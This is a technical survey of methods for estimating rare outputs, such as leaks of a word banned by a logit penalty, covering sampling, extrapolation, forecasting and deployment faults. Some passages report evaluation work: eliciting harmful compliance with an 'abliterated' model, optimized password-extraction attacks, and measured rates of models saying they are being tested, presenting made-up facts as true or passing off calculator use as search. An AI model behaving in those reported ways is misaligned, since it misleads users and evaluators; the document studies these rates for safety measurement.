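When *β* is positive, the software always accepts a text with a higher score. At *β* = 0.5, it would have a 37% chance of accepting a text that scores 2 points lower. If it rejects the new text, it keeps the old one and tries again from another position. After enough steps, the texts follow the model's distribution multiplied by exp(*βs*), which favors high scores. The model's token probabilities cancel out of the acceptance rule because the model wrote the new ending, so the method needs only generated text.

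The software repeats this for several values of *β*. Small values give texts with moderately unusual scores, and large values give extreme ones. The multistate Bennett acceptance ratio, a standard procedure from computational chemistry, then combines the sets of texts. It finds each set's relative weight by comparing scores where neighboring sets overlap, which recovers the probabilities under the original model.

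Dorman and colleagues compared direct sampling with transition path sampling on TinyStories-8M, using 100-token continuations of one prompt. One of their scores was a readability index, and the rare event was text too difficult for children. Each method generated roughly 400 million tokens. This amounted to about 4 million complete texts for direct sampling and about 8 million rewritten texts for transition path sampling, which replaces only half of a text on average. Direct sampling found few or no texts in the tails, while transition path sampling gave estimates for probabilities several orders of magnitude smaller. Many of the extreme texts it found repeated a syllable dozens of times, and the model gave this nonsense a high probability.

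The tail estimates are probably right only to within an order of magnitude, since some of them changed by nearly 100% when the team doubled the number of steps. Large values of *β* also made the process get stuck on a single extreme text, because almost any change made the score less extreme.

Two other limitations matter more for leaks. First, early tokens rarely change. In a 100-token text, a random cut falls before the tenth token only about 10% of the time, and the software usually rejects the new text because it has lost nearly everything that made the old one unusual. If a leak depends on how a text begins, the process may never find the right beginning. Second, the method needs a score with many possible values, and whether a text contains a forbidden word has only two. Dorman and colleagues recommend guiding the process with a related quantity that varies more smoothly.

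Yang and colleagues tested transition path sampling on the appearance of a given token in a short text, for which they had reliable reference values. They gave it 1.38 times the computing time needed to train their own proposal and make an estimate from 128 samples. It was accurate for moderately frequent tokens but recorded no occurrences of tokens with a probability below about 10⁻⁵. They attribute this failure to the method's local changes, which make isolated groups of texts hard to reach. The comparison comes from the developers of a competing method and uses only one computing budget, and a longer run or a better guiding score might improve the result. It is still the only check of transition path sampling against reliable values for events this rare.

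### Splitting in activation space

Parulekar and Liu apply adaptive multilevel splitting to the model's internal activations instead of its text. They use Wu and Hilton's benchmark of rare next tokens for random inputs. Their score is the token's logit minus the highest logit among the other tokens, and the event occurs when the score reaches zero.

The software starts with activations typical of the inputs and discards those with the lowest scores. It then copies the survivors and moves each copy slightly at random so that they differ, rejecting any move that would take the score below the current threshold. It repeats these steps, raising the threshold each round until it reaches zero. The estimate is the product of the fractions that survived each round. Activations are continuous, so the software can make small changes to them, which is hard to do with words.

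The estimate is biased for real inputs. The random moves require a formula for the distribution of activations, and Parulekar and Liu fit one that treats the coordinates as independent after rescaling. This formula can be wrong in the tails, where the estimate depends on it most. They attribute some severe underestimates to this error. The sampler may also make too few moves between thresholds, and it may reach activations that no text could produce.

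In tests on one-, two- and four-layer models, splitting avoided most of the zero estimates that importance sampling gave and had less bias than the better of Wu and Hilton's extrapolation methods. But its errors varied more from token to token. The reference values are also noisy for the rarest tokens, with a relative standard error of about 48% at a probability of 10⁻⁹. No one has shown that the method works on models as large as those in use today, or for whole texts.

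### Scoring estimates by the cost of errors

Which method came out ahead depended on how Parulekar and Liu scored the errors. They argue that the score should reflect what each kind of mistake would cost. For a true probability *q* and an estimate *p*, their loss is

*q*ᵅ⁻² × ∫ (*t* − *q*)(*t* + *ε*)⁻ᵅ d*t*, with *t* running from *q* to *p*.

The small constant *ε* keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, and the factor in front makes a tenfold error count about the same for common and rare events. The exponent *α* sets how heavily underestimates are penalized relative to overestimates. If we ignore *ε*, the loss penalizes a tenfold underestimate as much as a tenfold overestimate at *α* = 1.5, and 4.8 times as much at *α* = 2. At *α* = 0, the loss corresponds to squared error, which penalizes underestimates far less than overestimates.

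At *α* = 1.5, splitting was the best method on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as good as the extrapolation method on the two-layer model. At *α* = 2, the extrapolation method was best because it tended to overestimate, and underestimates were penalized more heavily.

For a logit penalty, an underestimate means more leaks than the developer planned for. An overestimate may lead the developer to choose a larger penalty than necessary, which would make the text somewhat worse. A company that could be sued over a single leaked name would want a high *α*, while a developer only trying to avoid clichés might prefer one near 1.5 or below. Choosing *α* before comparing methods is safer, since a value chosen afterward could favor almost any of them.

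### Grouping by the forbidden log-odds

A weighted ensemble for a penalized model needs a grouping variable, and the log-odds of the forbidden mass are an obvious candidate. The penalty *b* lowers the log-odds of every partial text by the same amount, so their ranking is the same at any penalty. No published study appears to have tested this grouping variable. The closest precedent is Parulekar and Liu's score, which also compares a target token's logit with those of the alternatives, but they used it for activations at a single step and without a penalty.

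In one version, the model would write under a hard ban, and at each checkpoint the software would group the partial texts by their highest forbidden log-odds since the last checkpoint. Grouping by the highest value is probably better than grouping by the current one, because a name can be very likely at one point in a sentence and almost impossible in the middle of the next word. At the end, the software would apply the earlier formula for the leak probability of texts written under a ban and average the results using the weights. The formula works for every value of *b*.

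This could help a great deal if the context that forces the word builds up over many tokens. Suppose the third stage of the football example is a sentence that needs the captain's name, with a forbidden mass of 0.9999. One story in a million reaches such a sentence. For a precision of 10%, we would have to average the leak probabilities over about 100 million ordinary stories. The captain's name presumably becomes somewhat more likely once a story is about football, and more likely again once it is about the club, so we could use the log-odds to select the right stories at each stage. In the ideal case, about 90,000 partial stories would be enough. The twofold gain that Liu and colleagues measured is a more realistic guide to the gain on real text.

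The log-odds would not help if the hard context arose in a single step. In the two-context example, one step in 100,000 is confident, and all partial texts look alike before it, so there is nothing to group them by. After that step, copying the text only repeats a draw whose probability the software has already computed. The uneven weights could even make the estimate worse than simple averaging.

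A user's request for the forbidden word is the extreme case, because the context is there before the model writes anything. Liu and colleagues kept the prompt fixed, as did Dorman and colleagues. Each partial text could instead start from a different real prompt, but splitting can only copy prompts that are already in the sample. If one prompt in 100,000 asks for the forbidden word, a run with 14,336 prompts has an 87% chance of including none of them. Importance sampling can address this by deliberately adding such prompts and reweighting them.

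In a middle case, the log-odds stay low until late even though the text has been heading toward the word for some time. In a story about an unnamed club captain, for example, the next-token probability of his name may stay low until someone asks who he is. The model's activations might separate such stories earlier, which is why Liu and colleagues used them for the first checkpoints. The same hybrid, with log-odds in place of the toxicity score, seems worth trying.

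A poor grouping makes the estimate less precise but not biased, so the idea is easy to test. A developer could choose a word and a penalty for which direct sampling finds about a hundred leaks, run the weighted ensemble 40 times with log-odds groups and 40 times with random groups, and compare the variation between runs with the variation in direct counts. A gain at that leak rate would not guarantee one at a much lower rate, because the remaining leaks may come from different contexts.

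## Extrapolating from common leaks to rare ones

Unlike the methods described so far, extrapolation does not require finding rare leaks or the contexts that lead to them. A developer measures leaks under conditions where they are common, fits a line and extends it to the conditions of interest. The horizontal axis can be either the number of prompts or the strength of an intervention, such as the size of the penalty. In both cases, the estimate depends on the assumption that the line still holds in a range where nobody has taken measurements.

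### Mixing a model with a less safe version

Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, estimated how often a model complies with a harmful request that it almost always refuses. Their method, Logit Path Extrapolation, needs a second version of the model that complies more often. They used Qwen 3 4B and an "abliterated" copy, which lacks the internal direction associated with refusing. The method samples each token using a weighted average of the two models' logits. The weight on the original model is *α*, so *α* = 1 is the original and *α* = 0 is the abliterated copy.

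For each request, the method has three stages:

1. **Search.** Starting at *α* = 0.95 and going down in steps of 0.05, the software generates 10 responses at each setting until at least half of them comply.
2. **Measure.** It then goes back up toward *α* = 1 and generates more responses at each setting, between 13 and 100 depending on the experiment. It stops at the first setting where none complies.
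3. **Extend.** It fits a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate, using only rates below 50%, and reads off the value at *α* = 1.

For instance, if compliance fell from 30% at *α* = 0.6 to 3% at *α* = 0.7, the line would give a compliance rate of three in 100,000 for the original model.

Pernice and Aranguri tested this on requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful prompts, keeping only those with no compliant response in 100 attempts. They split these requests by whether 100,000 attempts produced at least one compliant response, then checked how well each method's estimates separated the two groups. Logit Path Extrapolation did as well as direct sampling while using up to 30 times fewer responses.

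This result concerns ranking, not the accuracy of each rate. The metric, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen request from the first group gets a higher estimate than one from the second, so it would be the same if every estimate were 100 times too high. The groups may also contain errors, because a single false flag by the judge model moves a request from the second group to the first.

The method also beat a fairly basic form of importance sampling. Pernice and Aranguri used the abliterated model alone as the proposal, without the mixing and switching that Angell and colleagues use to control the importance weights.

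### Testing the rates themselves

In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write more secure code, estimated how often it still wrote an insecure version, and compared the estimates with direct counts. In one task, the model must compare two secret values in a way that always takes the same time. A plain equality test counts as a failure, because its running time can reveal something about the secret. A sample of 2,000 outputs typically contains no failures.

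ALE calculates how much the fine-tuning changed each token's log-probability, then reverses the change, going past the original model if necessary, until failures are common. Goodfire's *Model Diff Amplification* had used similar arithmetic to expose rare behaviors. To estimate a rate, ALE needs only one batch of 1,024 judged outputs at one amplified setting, which a scan that needs no judging helps choose. The share of outputs that fail gives a point on the line. The slope at that point is the average rate at which the failed outputs' log-probabilities change with the setting, which ALE can compute from the token probabilities.

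Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the direct count, for rates down to a few in 100,000. Twelve were for whole functions, where failures can take several forms, and the two worst of these were about eight times too low and five times too high. Importance sampling from the same outputs did better when the amplified model wrote the same failing programs as the real one, but otherwise its estimates could be more than 70 times too low.

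This is good evidence that linear extrapolation can work over several orders of magnitude, though only for one model, fixed prompts and short pieces of code. Reichherzer and colleagues call the straight line an empirical finding. The log-odds between any two tokens change linearly with the setting, but the logarithm of the failure rate for whole outputs need not. The line bends as the rate approaches 100%, so ALE gives no estimate if more than half of the amplified outputs fail.

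### From weak penalties to strong ones

A logit penalty fits this scheme because the less safe version can be the same model without its penalty. Averaging the two sets of logits with weight *α* then gives a penalty of *αb*. A developer could count leaks at a few small penalties, fit a line to the logarithm of the leak rate and extend the line to the penalty in use. No one appears to have published a test of this, but the odds formula gives the expected result in simple cases.

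Extrapolation should work well for a single context. At a step with a forbidden mass of 0.9999, penalties of 12 and 13 leave residual probabilities of 5.8% and 2.2%. A line through the logarithms of these probabilities gives 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ at *b* = 20, where the true value is 2.1 × 10⁻⁵. Both measurements are well below 50%, so they lie past the bend in the curve.

Averaging over contexts is what causes trouble. The two-context example, in which one step in 100,000 is confident, is one case. In a second case, which we can call the hidden-context example, most steps have a forbidden mass of 0.001, and one in a million has a forbidden mass of 0.999999. The table shows what a least-squares line gives when the developer measures the exact per-step leak rate at four neighboring penalties:

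| Example | Penalties measured | Target *b* | Rate from the line | True rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-context | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 10 | 9.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 times too high |
| Two-context | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 15 | 9.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 300 times too high |
| Hidden-context | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 10 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 21 times too low |
| Hidden-context | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 15 | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 700 times too low |

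In the two-context example, the rate falls by less than 3% between penalties of 2 and 5, so the line is almost flat and does not predict the steep fall that begins near *b* = 9. In the hidden-context example, leaks at ordinary steps fall nearly in proportion to *e*⁻ᵇ at small penalties. The line continues that fall, but the real rate levels off at about one in a million, where only the confident steps still leak.

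The extrapolation can fail even when the line fits well, as in both examples, where all the measured rates are within half a percent of the line. Using only rates below 50% doesn't prevent this, because the overall rate can be low even when the rate at some steps is high. In the two-context example, the overall leak rate is about one in 100,000, but the forbidden token is almost certain to appear at the steps that produce nearly all the leaks.

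More precise measurements could in principle reveal the hidden contexts, which add 2% to the leak rate at *b* = 3. Detecting a 2% excess at two standard errors takes about 10,000 leaks, or roughly 200 million steps. Counting leaks directly at *b* = 10 over the same number of steps would yield about 200 and make the extrapolation unnecessary.

#### Limits on the slope

The odds formula does put limits on how fast leaks can fall. For fixed contexts, the slope of the logarithm of the per-step leak rate is

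−(1 − *ρ*),

where *ρ* is the average residual probability at the steps where leaks occur. This is the same kind of slope that ALE calculates from its failed outputs. It is close to −1 when leaks come from unlikely tokens and close to 0 when they come from nearly certain ones. In the hidden-context example, it starts near −1, rises to about −0.07 at *b* = 10 and returns to nearly −1 well above *b* = 14.

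A similar limit applies to the per-sequence leak rate *q*, even though the penalty changes the text. The earlier formula for *q* averages over texts written under a hard ban, which are the same for every *b*. Raising the penalty by one unit divides each such text's chance of a leak by at most *e* and never increases it. So if a developer measures *q* at a penalty of *b*₀, its value at a larger penalty *b* must lie between

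*q*(*b*₀) × *e*^−(*b* − *b*₀) and *q*(*b*₀).

This holds for forbidden tokens with ordinary sampling at temperature 1. It doesn't depend on a straight-line relationship, but when extrapolating from *b* = 5 to *b* = 15, the upper end of the range is about 22,000 times the lower end. The upper end may still be useful if the measured rate is already acceptable.

A developer with access to the token probabilities can convert the stored log-odds to any penalty, as described earlier, instead of fitting a line. In the two-context example, about 100 leaks at *b* = 5 would be enough to estimate the rate at *b* = 15 to within 10%, if the penalty does not change which contexts the model reaches. In the hidden-context example, only about one leak in 50 at *b* = 3 comes from a confident step, so the developer would need several thousand leaks for the same precision. Fitting a line makes most sense when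 an interface returns only text, and then mainly for one prompt at a time.

### From few prompts to many

The second kind of extrapolation keeps the penalty fixed and asks what will happen when many more people use the system. A test might cover 1,000 prompts, while the service receives millions. Jones and colleagues developed a method for forecasting how badly the worst of those prompts will turn out, even if no test prompt has produced the unwanted output. For *n* test prompts and *N* prompts in use, the method has four steps:

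1. For each test prompt, estimate the probability *p* that a response contains the unwanted output.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −log(−log *p*). The score has no upper limit, so extending a line through the scores can never give a probability above 1.
3. Take the ten highest scores. The highest stands for a share of about 1/*n* of all prompts, the second highest for 2/*n*, and so on. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share against the score.
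4. Extend the line to a share of 1/*N* and convert the score there back to a probability. This is the forecast for the worst of *N* prompts.

Suppose a test of 1,000 prompts suggests that one prompt in 100 has a probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. On the straight line through these two points, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the logarithm of the worst probability by two thirds. The forecast worst probability is therefore 0.2% for 10,000 prompts, 1.7% for 100,000 and 6.5% for a million.

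The same line also forecasts the share of prompts whose probability of producing the output exceeds a chosen threshold, and the chance that the output appears at least once when each of *N* prompts gets one response. This last forecast is closest to what a developer who has forbidden a word wants to know.

#### Tests of the forecasts

Jones and colleagues mostly studied requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They generated 100,000 prompts for each topic and used Claude models from 2024, without a logit penalty. To avoid sampling thousands of responses per prompt, they usually calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence, or of a keyword within it. Their method fits a line to the ten highest scores, and for comparison they also fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. The errors below are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 is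 a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Test prompts | Prompts forecast | Average error | Error with a normal distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability for the worst prompt | 100 to 1,000 | 10,000 to 90,000 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold | 100 to 1,000 | Not applicable | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one appearance | 1,000 | 10,000 to 500,000 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The longest forecasts used 100 test prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, a jump of nearly three orders of magnitude. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, but some of the probabilities were as low as 10⁻⁴⁰. With 900 test prompts, 86% of forecasts for the worst of 90,000 were within a factor of ten. Across all settings, 34% of forecasts for the worst prompt were too low, so the method overestimated more often than it underestimated.

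A smaller experiment sampled 100 or 500 responses per prompt and counted any that contained the keyword. The average error was only 0.17, a factor of about 1.5. However, these events were much more common, and simply reusing the highest probability from the test set gave an error of 0.47.

Importance sampling can make the first step cheaper. Angell and colleagues point out that the probability of one handcrafted sentence is a poor substitute for the probability of any harmful response, and they used their estimates of the latter for the 7,725 reworded requests described earlier. They put 30% of these in a test set and used it to forecast the rest. If *F*(*τ*) is the share of test prompts with a probability of at most *τ*, the chance that the worst of *N* new prompts exceeds *τ* is

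1 − *F*(*τ*)ᴺ.

The forecasts matched the remaining 70% well. But the method uses the observed distribution without fitting a tail, so it cannot forecast anything worse than the worst test prompt. If no test prompt exceeds *τ*, the forecast is zero for any *N*. The test was also fairly easy. If the split was random, nearly every original request had rewordings in both sets, so the result applies more to new wordings of familiar requests than to new requests.

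#### Forecasting under a penalty

Nobody seems to have tried either method on a penalized model, where it is unclear which quantity to fit the line to. The straight tail that Jones and colleagues assume could hold for the forbidden mass before the penalty or for the residual probability after it, but generally not for both.

In the example with 1,000 test prompts, suppose that each probability is the forbidden mass at the one step where the word could appear. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts is then a forbidden mass of 1.7%, which a penalty of 10 reduces to 7.7 × 10⁻⁷. If the developer applies the penalty first and then fits the line to the residual probabilities, the forecast is 3.7 × 10⁻⁶, nearly five times as high. The gap would widen if the developer extrapolated further, and only data from more prompts could show which forecast is better.

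### Why the forecasts err

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026; earlier titled *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*) separates the error in the forecast for the worst prompt into three main parts, which can shift the forecast in different directions.

The first part is noise from the limited number of test prompts, and it usually makes the forecast too high. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,000 event and the tenth highest as one in 100. For random draws, the average rarities on a logarithmic scale are about one in 1,800 and one in 105. The real scores cover a wider range of rarity than the method assumes, so the fitted scores rise too fast as prompts become rarer. Assigning shares to the scores differently can remove this bias, but not the noise.

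The second part comes from the shape of the tail. The forecast is too high if the scores rise more slowly than a straight line as prompts become rarer, and too low if they rise faster. Extrapolating from a fitted distribution can have a similar weakness. Parulekar and Liu attribute overestimates of rare events mainly to outliers in the model's activations, which break the assumption that they are independent.

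The third part appears when the test prompts include none from a rare group with high probabilities. The ten highest scores then come only from common prompts, and the forecast can be far too low. Schwarzer and Niekum included such a group in a game where a model must not reveal a password. Specially optimized attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test set of 44 usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one.

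Their forecasts were also too low on real prompts, in the test that most closely resembles forbidding a word. They took 85,601 prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and calculated the probability that the response to each would begin with a word from a list of offensive words. For 11 models with between 270 million and 32 billion parameters, they used 44 test prompts at a time to forecast the highest probability in larger sets. At the set size where the typical underestimate was largest for each model, the true highest probability was 5 to 246 times the forecast, depending on the model. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

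These figures describe the worst set size for each model, not the average, and 44 prompts is a small test. Still, they cast doubt on the idea that the forecast reliably overestimates the risk. In another WildChat experiment, Schwarzer and Niekum forecast a score based on the probability of harmful tokens for ten times as many prompts as they had tested. The average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and clearly too high with 25,000.

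The proposed remedy is to fine-tune the model until the forecast becomes accurate. This reduced the squared error about 60-fold in the password game, and a version that barely changed the model reduced it about threefold on WildChat. The training needs scores for many large sets of prompts that already include the rare kind, so it helps most when a developer will make many similar forecasts later.

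### Prompts that ask for the forbidden word

For a logit penalty, the most obvious rare group is prompts that ask for the forbidden word. A user may want the word spelled, translated, quoted or repeated, which leaves the model almost no alternative to writing it. These prompts may be too rare to appear in a test, but the model is far more likely to write the word in response to them than to any others.

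Suppose one prompt in 100,000 asks for the word and has a forbidden mass of 0.9999 at the step where the answer belongs. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of containing no such prompt, while a million prompts in use would contain about ten. If the other prompts follow the line in the earlier example, the comparison for a million prompts is:

| | Forecast for the worst prompt | Actual worst prompt | Error |
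|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.065 | 0.9999 | 15 times too low |
| *b* = 10 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.31 | 100,000 times too low |

The penalty makes the forecast much worse because it has little effect on prompts containing a request for the word. The ten such prompts would produce about three leaks in total.

We can learn little about this situation from the results of Jones and colleagues, because they removed such prompts. When they tested requests about chlorine gas, for example, they discarded every prompt containing the keyword "bleach". This made sense for their purpose, since an attacker who already knows the answer doesn't need to ask. For a forbidden word, the same filter would remove many of the prompts most likely to cause a leak.

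A larger random test would eventually include the missing group, but it would need about 300,000 prompts for a 95% chance of drawing even one from that group. Adding such prompts deliberately and reweighting them, as in importance sampling, is more efficient. The developer can then use the line to estimate the rate for the remaining prompts, though it may still miss other groups the developer has not thought of.

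## Deployed systems: reports, faults and traffic

The methods so far estimate the leak rate for a particular model, penalty and sampler. In a deployed system, each request also passes through routing, hardware and sampling code that the developer may never see. If any of these weakens or drops the penalty, the real leak rate can be far above the estimate. The evidence on deployed systems comes from user complaints, providers' accounts of faults and counts from real traffic, but only the complaints concern logit penalties directly.

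### Bans that seemed to fail

A gpt-3.5-turbo user reported on OpenAI's developer forum that a token with a bias of −100 still appeared in about 40% of outputs at a temperature of 1.2. The token was " [", a space and an opening bracket, and the prompt told the model to follow a pattern and use square brackets. Without the bias, the model always wrote the bracket.

The odds formula alone can't plausibly account for this. If the software subtracts the penalty before dividing by the temperature, a penalty of 100 acts like one of 83. A residual probability of 40% means log-odds of −0.4, so the log-odds before the penalty would have been about 83. All other tokens together would have had a probability of about 10⁻³⁶. The bracket's raw logit would have been more than 99 above any other token's, whereas the highest median lead Cooper and colleagues measured was 19. The lead would also have had to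 match the penalty closely, because the residual probability rises from 5% to 95% over only six units of log-odds.

Other users suggested that the bracket belonged to a longer token, that the service considered only some of the logits, or that it added random noise. None of the replies settled the question. The simplest explanation seems to be that the model produced the same text with different tokens, a lone space followed by "[". This looks exactly like the single token " [", and the service apparently returned no token probabilities at the time that could have distinguished the two. If " [" had a probability of 0.9999 and the lone space had 0.00004, a perfect ban on " [" would raise the lone space to 40%. The output would look the same if a fault dropped the penalty from 40% of requests.

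In a second case, the penalty clearly worked on the penalized tokens. In the September 2024 forum post *Gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18 outputs non-English words*, xiao.lu described asking the model to summarize a conversation about a "phone call or online chat" with a bias of −100 on "online". In the summary, the customer preferred "an онлайн chat", with the Russian word for "online". With all four capitalized and spaced versions of the word blocked, the model still switched languages, sometimes to Russian, sometimes to Korean or others. Another user got Korean, Chinese and Spanish words for "experience". Both users found the problem only in gpt-4o-mini.

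As with respelled names, if "online" has a probability of 0.999 and a translation of it has 0.0005, banning "online" raises the translation to 50%. A search for "online" would miss the leak in such a summary, but a reader would notice it. In xiao.lu's tests, an instruction to reply only in the user's language did not help, and one version turned the whole output into Spanish.

Latitude, the company behind the text game AI Dungeon, banned words more systematically. *Controlling GPT-3 with Logit Bias* explains that players could list words they didn't want in their stories, such as "suddenly", which often came just before a character's death. The software searched GPT-3's vocabulary for every single-token form of the word, regardless of capitalization, and gave each form a bias of −100. It found three forms of "suddenly", but not the lowercase form without a leading space, which takes more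 than one token. For words split into several tokens, the software made the first token less likely, which also blocked some acceptable words. Latitude published no failure rate.

These reports can't be used to estimate a leak rate for ordinary use, because people post when a ban fails and nobody knows how many similar requests worked as intended. Even the 40% figure comes from repeated runs of one prompt that asked for the forbidden token. The reports are useful as a list of failures to test for.

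### Faults in the sampling software

Providers have published several faults that changed which tokens their systems produced. In Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), the company describes three that overlapped in August and September 2025:

- **Routing.** Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. The fault affected 0.8% of that model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour.
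- **Corrupted output.** A wrong setting on servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should rarely appear. Some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters.
- **Lost tokens.** A compiler error affected the step that picks out the most likely tokens. Parts of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so they could disagree about which token ranked first, and the software sometimes dropped the most likely token altogether.

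Anthropic gives no share of traffic for the second and third faults. Its OpenAI-compatible layer ignores logit penalties, so the faults are evidence about sampling software in general. But either could undo a penalty. An error that raises a forbidden token's probability after the software applies the penalty overrides it. Losing the top token can also make a forbidden token more likely. Suppose an allowed token has a probability of 0.999 and a forbidden one has one in a million after the penalty. If the allowed token disappears, the forbidden one rises to one in 1,000, unless truncation removes it.

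The third fault was also hard to reproduce, because the same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next, depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. A developer who tested the same model on another machine could easily have seen nothing wrong.

OpenAI found a related fault in Codex, its coding agent, which restricts the tokens the model may choose so that the output fits a required format. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that an error in this step produced token sequences unlike those the model had learned from, and some answers switched language in mid-sentence. The team estimated that the fault affected less than 0.25% of sessions. The case resembles a logit penalty because the fault was in code that changes the model's choice of tokens.

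Limited numerical precision can also distort very small probabilities, usually without anyone noticing. According to the documentation for JAX, Google's numerical computing library, its sampling function is by default biased for events with a probability below about 10⁻⁷. The function adds random noise to every logit and picks the token with the highest total. In 32-bit arithmetic the noise can't exceed about 16, so a token whose logit is too far below the highest one is picked too rarely or never. A more precise mode raises the maximum noise to about 32 and lowers the probability threshold to about 10⁻¹⁴, but takes roughly twice as much computation.

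This error makes leaks rarer than the model's probabilities imply. If a forbidden token had a residual probability of 10⁻⁸ at every step, we would expect five leaks per million generations of 500 tokens, but the default sampler might produce far fewer. The error would hardly matter in the two-context example, where nearly all leaks come from steps with a residual probability of 2 × 10⁻⁵ even at *b* = 20.

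The software may also not apply a penalty in every decoding mode. vLLM's source code adds the logit bias to the raw logits. Its minimum-length rule has a second version for speculative decoding, in which a fast method drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together, but its logit-bias class does not. Other code may well apply the bias then, but a developer who turns on speculative decoding should test that the bias still works.

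### How much a fault adds to the leak rate

Suppose a fault switches the penalty off for a share *f* of requests, and a share *q*₀ of those then contain the forbidden output. With *q*(*b*) as the leak rate when the penalty works, the total is

(1 − *f*) × *q*(*b*) + *f* × *q*₀.

The second term does not depend on *b*. If the fault affects one request in 100,000 and half of those requests leak, it adds five leaking generations per million, whether *b* is 15, 20 or 100.

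Setting *q*₀ to one half suits an assistant that would name a competitor in half its answers without a penalty. The fault adds fewer leaks when the word is rarer. In the two-context example, only about 0.55% of generations would contain the word without a penalty, so the same fault adds about 0.055 leaks per million. When the penalty works, 15 leaks per million remain at *b* = 15, 0.1 at *b* = 20 and 0.0007 at *b* = 25. The fault therefore becomes the main cause of leaks when *b* is just above 20.

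The published faults give some idea of realistic values for *f*. None of them is known to have switched off a penalty, so the last column is only hypothetical:

| Fault | Share affected | Leaks per million if that share lost its penalty and half then leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude routing, worst hour | 16% of Sonnet 4 requests | 80,000 |
| Claude routing, at first | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests | 4,000 |
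| Codex language switching | Under 0.25% of sessions | Under 1,250 |
| Claude routing on Amazon Bedrock, peak | 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests | 900 |
| Claude routing on Google's Vertex AI | Under 0.0004% of requests | Under 2 |

An assumed rate of one in 100,000 is therefore modest compared with the rates of faults that providers have noticed and published. Smaller faults presumably often go unnoticed.

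Faults also cause leaks to cluster. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the exchange probably went there too. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one misrouted message. A test on one account on one afternoon could miss such a fault completely or hit it repeatedly.

### Counts from real traffic

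No provider seems to have published a leak rate for a penalized word. The closest equivalent is OpenAI's investigation of a word its models had begun to overuse. *The Goblin Incident* (Vaughan, 2026), citing the company's post-mortem, reports that mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1, and mentions of "gremlin" by 52%. An optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of traffic but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin". The word was therefore nearly 80 times as frequent per unit of traffic with that personality as without it.

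Two thirds of the goblin mentions came from one personality, so a test that left it out would have missed them. This unevenness, seen here in real use, is also what makes leak rates hard to estimate. OpenAI responded by instructing the model not to talk about goblins and several other creatures, rather than by using a logit penalty. The figures Vaughan gives are relative, so they don't show how many answers contained the word.

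Absolute rates are available for other kinds of unwanted output. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four OpenAI models, using a separate model to grade the answers for 20 kinds of misbehavior. For GPT-5.4, the rates ranged from about 2 per 100,000 answers for reasoning text stating that the model was being tested to 322 per 100,000 for presenting made-up facts as true. These rates are far above one in a million, and they include any grading errors.

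The study leaves out traffic from OpenAI's developer interface, business accounts and temporary chats. Developers set logit penalties through that interface, so even a provider that counts carefully may miss the applications that use them.

### Replaying traffic before release

Williams and colleagues also tried to predict these rates in advance. They took conversations with an earlier model, removed everything after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next answer. The share of bad answers was the forecast for the new model, which they later compared with its real traffic. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 answers:

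| Behavior | Forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Saying it is being tested | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Support for extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Using the browser as a calculator and presenting it as a search | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 127.2 | 322.3 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median error was a factor of 1.5 across the releases studied. That is very accurate compared with the extrapolation methods, although the events were also much more common. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like the previous model was about as accurate overall. The replay was more accurate mainly where rates had changed by at least half.

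The cause of the large errors matters more for a penalty. To find it, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own traffic. The model and prompts then matched real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the software, the tools or chance. For the worst forecasts, this difference was larger than the effect of using older prompts. Without it, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main problem was that its sampling pipeline differed from the one that served users, which it has since fixed. So an estimate can be wrong by an order of magnitude even with the right model and prompts, because the surrounding system differs.

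According to OpenAI, the method by itself can't measure events rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues add half an event to each count to avoid forecasts of exactly zero, so no events in 700,000 answers would become a rate of 0.07 per 100,000. The rule of three gives an upper limit six times as high.

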